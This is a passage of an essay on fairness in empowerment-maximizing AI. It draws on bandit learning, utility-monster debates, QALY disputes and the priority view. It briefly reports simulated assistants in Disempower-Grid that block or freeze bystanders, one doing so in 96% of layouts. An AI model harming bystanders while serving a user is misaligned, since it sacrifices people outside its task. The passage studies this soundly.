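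If the chooser knows everyone's growth curve and the number of rounds, giving every round to one person always produces the highest total. This is because, when yields only rise, a person's average gain per round is highest if they get all the rounds. Dividing the rounds therefore can't beat giving them all to the person with the highest average over all the rounds. Who that is depends on the number of rounds. In the example, it is Ana for up to 10 rounds and Ben for 12 or more.

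A chooser who doesn't know the curves or the number of rounds needs a different strategy. Patil and colleagues' algorithm keeps helping each person until they stop improving, and given enough time it brings everyone to their potential. They proved that, up to a constant factor, no other algorithm can guarantee a better total. Giving everyone equal turns can do much worse. With ten people, it can produce as little as a fiftieth of the best possible total, because nobody gets far enough up the curve.

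Patil and colleagues present this as good news because developing everyone serves the chooser's own interest. But Ben is protected because the AI can't fully predict how people will develop. As its predictions improve, its best plan moves closer to picking one person and ignoring the rest. The guarantee also does little to limit how long anyone waits, and a person who needs help this year may gain nothing from reaching their potential in ten years.

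### Learning less about the people it neglects

The AI also learns most about the people it helps. If it overestimates Ben's yield, it will help him, see the result and correct its estimate. But if it underestimates his yield, it won't help him, so it will get no evidence that could change its estimate.

Suppose help works for Ben 60% of the time and for Ana 50% of the time. The AI tries helping each of them once, then always picks the person with the better average. There is a 20% chance that the first attempt fails for Ben and works for Ana. Ben's average is then zero, and Ana's can never fall that low, so the AI never tries him again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes this failure and reports that similar ones remain fairly likely even when the algorithm starts with many observations of each option. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves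 that, in a broad class of problems, an algorithm that chooses this way has a fixed chance of settling permanently on an inferior option.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how this can happen to a whole group. In their model, firms hire workers one after another and share what they learn. The firms have no prejudice, and majority and minority workers are equally skilled, but the same test score or reference letter can mean different things for each group, so firms must learn to interpret them separately for each. If the first few minority hires do badly by chance, firms underrate later minority candidates, stop hiring them and learn nothing more about them. Komiyama and Noda call this "perpetual underestimation."

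When the two groups are equally large, candidates vary enough that firms keep hiring from both, and the loss per hire shrinks toward zero. When one group is smaller, the expected total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires. People who control a computer with a single switch are a very small group, so an AI that learns about them only by helping them could easily stop helping them, and therefore stop learning about them.

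Temporary measures can break the loop. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing hires from groups that firms know little about until there is enough data. The total cost of the subsidy hardly grows with the number of hires. They also examine the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. The rule gives underrated candidates a chance to show what they can do, but it can also unfairly deprive a skilled majority candidate of the job, so they favor using it only temporarily.

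An AI has more reason to experiment than these firms do, because each firm hires once and others benefit from what it learns. But if yields grow with help, the AI gives up more by experimenting later. In the first example, trying Ben means giving up 0.1 bits in the first round and 1.7 bits after ten. If developers retrain the AI on records of the people it has helped, the neglect can also spread to people who resemble Ben. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop, in which past decisions shrink a group's share of the data, in extreme cases to nothing.

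Better information solves only part of Ben's problem. An AI that maximizes the sum has a reason to avoid perpetually underestimating him, because doing so wastes help. But if Ana's yield really has grown to 2.6, an AI with accurate estimates will still give her the next unit.

### A model in which skills split

People could also diverge in skill even if everyone had the same AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose how much effort to put into a task. Effort builds skill, which fades over time. The AI sometimes does its part well and sometimes fails completely, and skilled people are better at telling which has happened.

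In their simplest example, an AI does a whole task correctly 80% of the time, and the effort of doing the task by hand offsets half the value of finishing it. An unskilled person can't tell good output from bad, so they know only that there is a 20% chance their effort is needed. That chance is too low to justify the effort, and they do nothing. A skilled person spots the failures and fixes them, and so keeps practicing. The unskilled person gets no practice, although without the AI both would have done the work.

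The model can also include a middle level of skill, at which people can already spot failures. If people who make no effort move up a level half as fast as skills fade, and people at the middle level move up twice as fast as skills fade, then in the long run 40% of people are at the bottom, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top. Aouad and colleagues compare this to the Matthew effect, the tendency of early advantages to produce further ones.

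The split occurs only if the AI is unreliable but good enough when it works, and if the ability to check it improves with skill. If everyone checks equally well, people cluster around a single level. The skill at which people start to treat the AI's output differently must also be low enough that they still have work to do themselves. If effort yields more than relying on the AI, the AI must also fail more than half the time. Even then, the split appears only for some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels. Aouad and colleagues proved the result for one simple relationship between effort and output, and they did not test it on data.

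This model shows that equal access can create unequal skills. It can't show whom an empowerment-maximizing AI would favor, because nobody in the model allocates anything. Whether an AI that maximizes the sum of people's empowerment would then widen the gap probably depends on whether users have to judge its advice themselves, as in the trials described earlier.

### When helping one person blocks another

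In all these cases Ben keeps what he started with, but in a shared space, helping Ana can leave him with less. Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to measure how often this happens. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal, and when they reach it, a new one appears elsewhere. Only the assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

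The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander into account. For each set of abilities, they used 100 layouts to test whether either assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowerment assistant | Bystander loses, goal-inferring assistant |
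|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable empowerment assistants did less harm than the one that could push and pull. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. They explain the 96% by saying that the goal-inferring assistant seems to treat the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them, while the empowerment assistant already expects the bystander to move at random.

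In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it had no reason to because the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the bystander stayed trapped.

The trapped bystander counts as disempowered only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box by accident. With no assistant, the bystander would be just as trapped. Someone who thinks an assistant only has to avoid interfering with bystanders would therefore object to the parked assistant but not to the one that leaves the box in place. That distinction is harder to defend if nothing except the assistant can move boxes.

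An AI that maximizes the sum of people's empowerment would count the bystander too. The joint test described earlier summed the empowerment of the user and the bystander. The bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where the user-only assistant had done harm, but the harm may well have remained in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals than before, but this left the user worse off. Yang and colleagues say that whether this trade is desirable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve.

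These percentages don't indicate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The researchers designed the layout generator to place boxes around the user, measured empowerment only three steps ahead, and simulated people who never changed their behavior when blocked. The joint test gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to choose other weights, a problem discussed in a later section. They also warn that the method may not scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

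An AI that maximizes the sum of everyone's empowerment may also take from one person to give to another. Yang and colleagues mention a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting times. Suppose Ben has four free slots, or 2 bits of empowerment, and each slot the AI transfers to Ana adds 1 bit to hers. Ben loses 0.42 bits with the first slot and 0.58 with the second, so the AI takes both. He would lose 1 bit with the third, so transferring it wouldn't change the total. But if each slot is worth 10% more to Ana than the one before, the third adds 1.21 bits, and the AI takes it too, leaving Ben with one slot and 0 bits.

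### Will empowered people empower others?

Concentrating help on Ana may also benefit Ben, because she may hire him, teach him or build something he can use. The sum objective already counts these gains, since Ben's bits are part of the total whoever provides them. Anyone who defends concentrating help on Ana for this reason is therefore predicting how much Ben will gain, and could be wrong.

In the ten-round example, Ben would gain 5.5 bits and Ana 6.1 if they took turns. If Ana got every turn, she would gain 9.8 bits more. To leave Ben as well off as taking turns would, she would have to pass on to him about 0.56 bits for each extra bit she gained. Over twenty rounds the figure falls to 0.35, because her yield has had longer to grow. If yields stayed constant at 1.0 for Ana and 0.9 for Ben, it would be 0.9.

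The reply is most convincing when many people can use the same thing at once. If Ana writes a free program that adds a tenth of a bit for each of a thousand people, the total is 100 bits, far more than the AI could add by helping Ben directly. But this doesn't justify favoring whoever has the highest yield. Ben may be the better person to help if he would write software for other switch users, who gain little from what Ana makes.

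Concentration benefits Ben only if Ana is both willing and able to share. What she makes must work with his equipment and in his language, and it must reach him while he still needs it. He must not lose more from her gains than she passes on to him. If she uses her new power to outbid him for an apartment or take over his customers, he may end up with less than he had. And the AI must have no way to give him the same thing directly with fewer resources.

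There is little evidence on whether these conditions hold. Heitzig and Potham left people's effects on one another's power to future work. They mention that one could measure the collective power of every group as well as each individual's, which might capture what Ana and Ben can do together, but they don't develop the idea. They also expect their AI to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, because their objective puts extra weight on people with little power. An AI maximizing the plain sum, which has no such weight, would accept the harm whenever Ana's gain was larger.

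Patterns of AI use suggest that early advantages are spreading among American states but not among countries. Anthropic reports that the five states with the most Claude use per person saw their share of per-person use fall from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. The top twenty countries' share rose from 45% to 48% between its two latest reports. These figures measure use of a product and don't establish who empowers whom.

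In the call-center study, the best workers' skills reached beginners only because the firm gave the beginners the assistant. If it had given the assistant only to the best workers, the beginners would have gained nothing from it directly. AI might even reduce what people pass on. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which each person's effort to learn adds to a shared stock of knowledge, and AI agents erode that stock.

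An AI that relied on Ana to help Ben would have to check that his empowerment was rising. If it has spent ten rounds helping only Ana, it has very little information about Ben, and it could keep crediting Ana with benefits to Ben that he never receives.

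## The utility monster, disability and the moral case against maximizing the total

Even if the AI is right about how much Ana and Ben would gain, it may be wrong to give her all the help. Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1974, when Robert Nozick described the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He was attacking the form of utilitarianism on which people should maximize total utility, roughly happiness or well-being. A utility monster gets enormously more utility "from any sacrifice of others than these others lose." Utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to give up whatever they have, including their lives, to feed the monster, and Nozick thought this was unacceptable.

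### Taking and withholding

The utility monster is troubling partly because its gain from another meal never falls below anyone else's. Most people gain less from a tenth meal than from a first, so a utilitarian feeding one of them would soon switch to someone else. The monster only has to gain more from each meal than any other individual would, not more than everyone else combined. If it gains 1 unit of utility from every meal and each of a million other people would gain 0.9, it gets all the meals, because each meal can go to only one of them.

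The utility monster is also troubling because other people lose things that were theirs to satisfy it. An AI that maximizes total empowerment may take nothing from anyone. If nobody had a prior claim to its ten hours, giving them all to Ana leaves Ben no worse off than he would be without the AI. Nozick's deeper complaint was that utilitarianism lets the state harm one person to benefit another. Someone who shares only that complaint could condemn sacrificing people to the monster and still accept the AI giving Ana all ten hours.

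This defense doesn't cover everything the AI might do. In the earlier meeting-slot example, the AI took free time from Ben because Ana gained more from it. Under the sum objective, taking from Ben is no different from withholding from him, since a bit he loses counts the same as a bit he fails to gain. And if the AI has replaced a public service that Ben could use, he has lost something even though the AI only declined to help him.

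In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell sets aside objections to harming people or demanding too much of them, because many other examples raise those. The remaining objection is that it seems absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's. This objection applies even to an AI that only withholds help.

### Could a person be an empowerment monster?

An empowerment monster would be someone whose yield stayed above everyone else's no matter how much help they received. Ana comes close when she hires helpers, since each new helper can add one bit. But she has to tell each helper what to do, and nobody can reliably bring about more outcomes than the number of different things they can do. Someone who picks among four options every ten seconds controls at most 12 bits a minute, or 5,760 bits in an eight-hour day. Once Ana reaches that limit, another helper adds nothing to her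 channel capacity for the day.

So no human could be an unlimited utility monster. That limit hardly helps Ben, because a small budget will run out long before Ana reaches her ceiling. Slower people also have lower ceilings. Someone who needs a minute for each choice among four options can control only 960 bits a day. Software agents could have far higher ceilings than any person, which would matter if an AI counted them among those it empowers.

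Derek Parfit replied to Nozick in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine a utility monster. To make up for the misery of billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life we know of. This reply works poorly for empowerment, because huge differences in bits are common. A typist who can send any string of 1,000 letters has about 4,700 bits of empowerment if every string counts as a different outcome, while someone who can signal only yes or no has 1 bit.

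But nobody would say that the typist's life is 4,700 times better, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Bits don't measure how much an outcome matters. An empowerment monster is therefore easier to imagine than Nozick's, but giving resources to one is harder to justify, because a utilitarian can at least say that Nozick's monster is getting something wonderful.

A crowd of ordinary people can have the same effect as a utility monster. In the water-filling example, Ana receives 9.9 units of help before Cleo receives any. With a thousand people like Ana, the AI would give them 9,900 units before it gave Cleo anything. None of the thousand would look greedy, and each might have only a modest amount of power.

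### Limiting what each goal can count for

Heitzig and Potham rate a person's ability to attain each goal with a number, C, between 0 and 1. They suggest that this natural range prevents domination by "utility monsters" whose utility has no upper bound. C also has a fixed scale because it is a discounted probability. By contrast, multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten wouldn't change what that person would choose, but would make them count for ten times as much in a utilitarian total.

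The empowerment measure rules out one kind of utility monster. Someone who wants a single thing scores at most 1 for it, however intensely they want it.

However, a person's power depends on the sum over all their goals, and limiting each goal to 1 doesn't limit the number of goals. Suppose Ana can attain one goal, and each unit of help doubles the number she can attain with certainty. After ten units she can attain 1,024 goals and has 10 bits of power, although C has never exceeded 1 for any of them. Ben gains 0.25 bits per unit, so he still gets no help under the sum objective.

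A finite list of goals puts a ceiling on power, because a person who could attain all G goals on the list would have log₂ G bits. The ceiling may be very high. If the AI's model has 300 independent yes-or-no facts and a goal for every combination of them, the ceiling is 300 bits. The ceiling also depends on who writes the list. Suppose Ana's goals are all letters she might send, and a developer replaces each one with four goals, one for each font. If Ana can choose the font, she gains 2 bits without being able to do anything new. Heitzig and Potham warn that the model's level of detail and the choice of goals could go wrong, and that developers might end up with convenient but inaccurate ones.

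A limit on each person's total would do somewhat more. Suppose the AI counts no more than 10 bits for anyone. With a budget of 10 units, it still gives everything to Ana. With 50 units, it gives her 10 and Ben 40, and both reach 10 bits. But if there are a thousand people like Ana, the AI spends 10,000 units on them before it helps Ben, because each unit still yields more bits when spent on them.

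Heitzig and Potham's full objective protects Ben by giving extra weight to people with little power. That weight would protect him even if C had no upper limit.

### Sen's disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

Sen made a similar objection without a utility monster. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), and again in *Equality of What?*, he compares a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any income. Suppose the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of their income, the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs, and they have a total income of 100 to divide. Total utility is highest when the pleasure-wizard gets 80 and the disabled person gets 20.

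An equal split would give the pleasure-wizard a utility of 7.1 and the disabled person 3.5. The utilitarian division gives them 8.9 and 2.2, so the disabled person's utility falls from half of the pleasure-wizard's to a quarter, while the total rises by only about 5%. Sen calls the disabled person doubly worse off, because they get less utility from the same income and also receive less income.

The result can be harsher when an AI maximizes total empowerment. If each added unit of resources gives a person the same number of bits, someone who gains half as many bits per unit as another person gets nothing, rather than a fifth of the budget.

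A utilitarian could avoid this objection by choosing a scale on which a person's extra utility reflects how important it is to help them. Helping the disabled person would then add more utility by definition. Sen accepts this move, but thinks it makes utilitarianism uncontroversial mainly because the theory then has so little content. The numbers would reflect a moral judgment already made rather than what people gain. A developer could likewise count each of Cleo's bits as fifty, but the total would no longer measure how much control people have.

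In 1973 Sen proposed the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person would be worse off than another at every level of income, the best division of a fixed total must give that person more income than the other. Both the utilitarian division and the equal split violate the axiom.

The axiom ignores how much each person gains, so it can require one person to give up a lot for another's tiny benefit. Suppose Ben starts with less power than Ana and gains 0.01 bits per unit of help, while she gains 1 bit. If the AI has 100 units and follows the axiom, it must give Ben more than 50. He gains about half a bit, and Ana ends up with about 50 bits fewer than if she had received all the help. The axiom would require this even if the help did nothing for Ben. By 1979 Sen had conceded that the axiom was stronger than his argument needed, and he called a critique by James Griffin "telling."

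His objection to utilitarianism does not depend on the axiom. Utilitarians who follow the formula look only at how much more each person would gain. Sen notes that any view that also gives even a little weight to how badly off people are will conflict with the formula. One can therefore object to giving Ana everything without thinking that Ben must get more than she does.

### Arguments for maximizing the total

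A unit that adds 0.25 bits to Ben's power would have added a whole bit to Ana's. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, calls this kind of loss a moral opportunity cost. The argument for avoiding that loss is compelling when everyone who might benefit is equally badly off. If the same money could buy working screen readers for either one blind person or four, nearly everyone would help the four. The same reasoning applies to empowerment as long as the bits represent control worth having.

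Another argument for utilitarianism appeals to impartiality. Richard Hare claimed that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and John Harsanyi claimed that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between equally urgent needs. Sen replies that impartiality is simple only when people are alike, because dividing a cake so that everyone would gain the same from one more slice then also leaves them equally well off. When people differ, one division usually can't do both, and Sen doubts that impartiality requires us to care only about what the next slice would add.

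The impartiality argument is weaker still for bits. If two people gain the same amount of utility, it is at least plausible that their interests have advanced equally, but this isn't plausible if they gain the same number of bits. One bit might let a paralyzed woman tell a nurse whether she is in pain, while another lets a programmer choose between two layouts for a web page. An AI that counts these bits equally may not be treating the two people's interests impartially.

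Harsanyi also imagined people choosing a rule for society without knowing who they would be in it. If they had an equal chance of being anyone, he argued, they would choose the rule with the highest average utility. The argument relies on defining utility by the gambles people would accept, and bits aren't defined that way. With ten units to divide, giving everything to Ana produces an average of 5 bits per person, and an equal split produces about 3.1. Someone with an even chance of being Ana or Ben could sensibly prefer the equal split, because it removes the risk of getting no help.

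Many utilitarians add that the problem rarely comes up, because money does less for people who already have a lot of it. Maximizing total utility then usually favors the poor. The same reasoning applies to empowerment when help adds a fixed number of options, but not when it multiplies the options people already have.

### A monster in agony

Chappell defends utilitarianism by replacing the monster's happiness with suffering. Like Parfit, Chappell doubts that anyone's happiness can grow without limit, even in an extremely long life. Giving up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred more or immediate death seems foolish, which suggests that the second fifty years add less than the first. Suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, so Chappell imagines someone who can't be killed and is in agony at every moment of an arbitrarily long life.

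Suppose a pile of resources belongs to nobody, and anything in it that could spare an ordinary person a week of mild suffering could instead spare a "Negative Utility Monster" a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get everything. If that is right, it isn't absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined. Chappell also thinks it defensible to take resources that people already own for the monster, even if they die as a result, but grants that this is much less obvious.

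The closest real case to a utility monster for empowerment is the paralyzed woman who could gain ten bits from a sensor. She would count as a monster if yield were the only test, yet few people would object if she got most of the budget. But her claim can't grow as large as that of Chappell's monster, because empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which can't fall below zero.

Chappell's reply does much less to justify giving everything to the programmer. Chappell offers two explanations of why people recoil from Nozick's monster but not from the one in agony. They may be unable to imagine limitless happiness, so they picture a creature that is already happy and would become only a little happier. Or they may accept the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The programmer starts out with a lot of power, so someone who holds the priority view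 could give everything to the monster in agony and still object to giving everything to her.

Chappell finds this result comforting for utilitarians because they already have answers to the priority view. They may say, for instance, that the priority view is a useful rule of thumb because resources usually do more for people who have less. That answer fails in the cases where an empowerment-maximizing AI would neglect people, because in those cases resources do more for people who already have plenty.

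Some people may object to concentration even when it favors the worst off. Chappell describes a case where the monster's well-being is −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten resources can relieve 2 points of suffering for the monster or 1 point for anyone else. Giving the monster all ten relieves 20 points and leaves everyone at −200. Giving one to each of the ten relieves only 11 points and leaves the monster at −218, but everyone gets something. Chappell would give the monster all ten, because it needs them more and gains more from them. Anyone who would rather spread them out must value sharing for its own sake, since giving the monster everything produces both the highest total and complete equality.

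### The dispute over quality-adjusted life years

Health economists have faced a practical version of this argument. They often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. As Nielsen explains, they multiply the years a patient spends in a given state of health by a number that is usually between 0, for death, and 1, for full health. Ten years at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. A health service that used its budget to produce as many QALYs as possible would follow a rule much like the sum objective.

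Nielsen gives an example in which there is only enough money for one of two treatments, each for a different group of ten patients. The first group includes one disabled person and the second includes five. Either treatment adds 20 years in full health for a patient without a disability, and 15 years at a quality weight of 0.8 for a patient with one. Treating the first group produces 192 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and treating the second produces 160. Maximizing total QALYs therefore means the second group goes untreated because more of its members are disabled.

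The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* illustrates the objection with two patients who need the same life-extending operation. One will return to full health and the other to a life rated at 0.7. The second patient already has the misfortune of worse health, which also weakens their claim to be kept alive.

An empowerment-maximizing AI could do the same thing. How much power people already have normally doesn't affect the sum objective, but it does when help prevents a complete loss of power, because the gain then equals the power they had. Suppose a fault shuts down the programmer's computer and the one used by the man with the switch, and the assistant has time to restore only one. The programmer would get back 10 bits and the man would get back 2, so the assistant would help the programmer only because the man had less power to begin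 with.

Peter Singer and three colleagues answered Harris in *Double Jeopardy and the Use of QALYs in Health Care Allocation* (1995). Much like Harsanyi, they asked what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be disabled. They argued that such people would want scarce treatment to go where it does the most good, because that gives each of them the best prospects. *The QALY is ableist* reports a related argument from other defenders, that it seems rational to count a year in poor health as worth less because most people say they would give up some of their remaining lifetime for better health.

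These answers show how a person might compare two lives they could have, but not that whoever can have the better life has a stronger claim to survive. Nielsen discusses an argument by Frances Kamm against that further claim. Someone who would otherwise have nothing may reasonably want half of what others have as much as the others want the whole. The man with the switch might gladly trade places with the programmer, yet want his own computer back just as much as she wants hers. The reply by Singer and colleagues is also weaker when applied to empowerment, because people who didn't know who they would be might not choose to maximize average bits.

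QALYs can even be negative. Some methods rate certain states of health as worse than death, and *The QALY is ableist* points out that extending the life of someone in such a state then counts as a loss. Under goal-count power, the AI similarly gave Ben's 19-item menu a negative rating.

Nielsen defends a compromise, arguing that it is easier to justify counting a difference in years than a difference in quality. In the example with two groups, 20 of the 32 QALYs are missing because the treatment adds fewer years for disabled patients, and the other 12 because each of those years is rated lower. An AI might similarly consider whether a repair is less likely to work for the man with the switch, but not whether he has fewer bits to restore.

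Health services seldom use QALYs to choose between individual patients. According to Nielsen, they usually compare treatments for the same condition, rely on averages from large groups, and offer an approved treatment to disabled and non-disabled patients alike. Greg Bognar therefore argues that critics have shown only that the method could discriminate. Nielsen replies that it can still discriminate indirectly, for example when drugs for conditions that mainly affect disabled people get low priority. An AI following the sum objective would lack all the safeguards Bognar relies on, because it would estimate each person's gain and choose between people directly.

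### How American law treats such measures

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 restricts the use of QALYs. The relevant section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, forbids a federally created research institute to use a cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care, and forbids the health secretary to use one to decide what Medicare covers. The ban includes any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability."

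In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services extended the restrictions to anyone who receives its funding. The Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) describes the rule as an update to existing regulations on disability discrimination. Its provision on *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits recipients from denying people a service, or reducing their chance of getting it, by using a tool that places less value on extending the lives of disabled people.

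The rule has survived so far, but in August 2026 the Justice Department and three states asked a court to strike down the parts of the department's disability regulations that concern living in the community. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemns the proposal but notes that it leaves the rest of the 2024 rule unchanged.

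Attempts to ban QALYs from all federal health programs have stalled. The House of Representatives passed a ban in February 2024 by 211 votes to 208, along party lines, as the Washington Examiner reported in *House votes to ban use of 'quality-adjusted life years'*, but the bill did not become law. The parties were closer on the principle than the vote suggests, since the 2020 Democratic platform, quoted in the debate record on govinfo, promised never to let QALYs be used to deny disabled people coverage. Supporters introduced a new version, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, in June 2025. A bill tracker lists no action since the day it was introduced.

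Replacing QALYs doesn't settle the dispute either. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, describes several alternatives, including one that gives every added year of life equal value. In Nielsen's example, the group with fewer disabled people would still have the higher total under this alternative, 195 years to 175. The disability-rights group DREDF argues in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs is illegal even alongside this alternative.

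The 2024 rule could plausibly apply to an empowerment-maximizing AI if a federally funded hospital used one to decide who gets life-extending treatment. A patient's low count of bits would then work much like a low quality rating. The rule would do less for Cleo if an AI denied her an hour of help with her computer because the hour would add few bits, since that decision doesn't discount the value of extending her life. She would have to rely on broader legal duties to accommodate disabled people.

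## Giving extra weight to the least empowered

An AI that adds up people's empowerment doesn't have to count every bit equally. It could count a bit for Ben as worth more than a bit for Ana because he has less power. He might then get help even though he gains less from each unit of it. Whether he does depends on how quickly the weight of a bit falls as a person's power grows. Choosing that rate is a moral decision, and somebody has to express it as a number before the AI can use it.

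### Priority and equality

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations could outweigh this.

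Parfit points out that people could agree with Nagel for two reasons. Some think it bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other. Others accept what Parfit calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, how the children compare with each other doesn't matter in itself. Parfit compares the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

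Valuing equality for its own sake differs from giving priority to the worse off when someone loses and nobody gains. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one respect, even though it wouldn't help people who are already blind. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. Many egalitarians reply that blinding people would still be worse overall, but Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, thinks the objection has considerable force even if it isn't decisive. An AI that valued equal power for its own sake would see some good in breaking Ana's tools, while an AI that gave priority to the worse off would see no good in it.

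The usual utilitarian case for favoring the badly off fails when they are harder to help, as the man with the switch is. Parfit notes that the Priority View avoids this problem. Its claim that a benefit matters less when it goes to someone better off is a moral one, so it doesn't depend on how much a given amount of help would benefit each person.

The Priority View doesn't settle how much more a benefit to the worse off should count. A large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh it, and Parfit says we have to judge what is large enough. He also assumes that each unit on his scale is an equal benefit at any level. Bits aren't equal in this way, because some matter far more to a person than others. Part of any extra weight on Ben's bits may therefore just correct for how unevenly bits measure benefit, and only the rest would be priority in Parfit's sense.

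### When only one person is affected

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that the Priority View treats a risk to one person the same way as a conflict between several people. Porter (2012) describes their main example in *In Defence of the Priority View*. A woman has an even chance of developing either a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk comfortably. Before anyone knows which it will be, she can have either a treatment that would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe or one that would cure the slight impairment, and she is indifferent between them.

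Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger choosing on the woman's behalf could reasonably be indifferent too. On the Priority View, the stranger must choose the treatment for the severe impairment, in some versions of the case even if the woman would prefer the other treatment. If the stranger is instead choosing for a group, half of whom will develop each impairment, Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that everyone should get the treatment for the severe one. But they think the reason has to do with the conflict between people. Some members of the group would bear a loss so that others could gain, whereas the woman on her own faces both the possible loss and the possible gain.

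Porter replies that it isn't counterintuitive to protect the woman from the risk of a life spent mostly in bed, even if she is indifferent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite surveys in which people agree with their judgment about the group, but Porter finds no comparable evidence for their judgment about the woman. Without such evidence, the objection rests on an intuition that supporters of the Priority View can reject.

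Parfit defends the view with a case in which two strangers are at levels 10 and 80, and nobody knows who is at which level. We could raise the worse-off person by 10 or the better-off person by 11. Raising the better-off person gives each of them a higher expected gain, 5.5 rather than 5, so it looks better for both. Parfit would still raise the worse-off person, because we know that one of the two is at level 10 and would otherwise get nothing. This argument is convincing for two people but less so for the woman on her own, because nobody else is competing with her for treatment.

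Philosophers still disagree about the two views. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses a case, which Otsuka himself discovered, that the Priority View seems to handle better than egalitarianism does. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection matters more for an assistant with a single user than for an AI dividing help among several people. It changes little in the second case because Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also favor the people with the severe impairment.

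### Heitzig and Potham's formula

Heitzig and Potham put extra weight on the least empowered with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

I_h is one person's goal-count power in bits, and the term 2^(−ξ I_h) measures how powerless that person is. The AI tries to make P large, which means making the sum of these terms over everyone small. With the inequality aversion ξ (xi) at 1, the term is 1 for someone with zero bits, a half for someone with one bit and about a thousandth for someone with ten. Each bit a person already has then halves the weight of a further small gain, so a small gain for the man with the switch, who has 2 bits, counts 256 times as much as the same gain for the programmer, who has 10.

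Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. P must depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are, and must rise without sudden jumps whenever anyone's power rises. If a person has the same power in two situations, that person must not affect which situation ranks higher. Adding someone with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Together, these requirements make P depend on a sum of terms, one for each person, and each term approaches a fixed ceiling as that person's power grows.

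The axiom about delay narrows the choice further. Because power is a logarithm, a delay that discounts everyone's chances by the same factor lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits. Only three kinds of term leave the ranking of situations unchanged after that loss: the bits themselves, an exponential that grows with them, and one that shrinks as they increase.

Heitzig and Potham add either of two further axioms to select the shrinking exponential. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is always an improvement, as long as the weaker person doesn't overtake the stronger one. The second is that some losses to one person are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A last axiom, about adding up one person's power across independent situations, produces the logarithm at the front.

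The proof assumes a preference for the least empowered, so it doesn't show that an AI ought to have one. The axiom about unlimited power alone rules out the sum objective, since one person with unlimited power would make the total infinite. Someone who thinks Ana's hundredth bit is worth as much as Ben's first would reject that axiom. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme.

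The axiom about delay has a large moral effect because it requires the weight of a gain to fall by the same fraction with every bit a person already has. A designer who wanted the weight to fall more gently, say in proportion to the number of bits, would have to give up the axiom.

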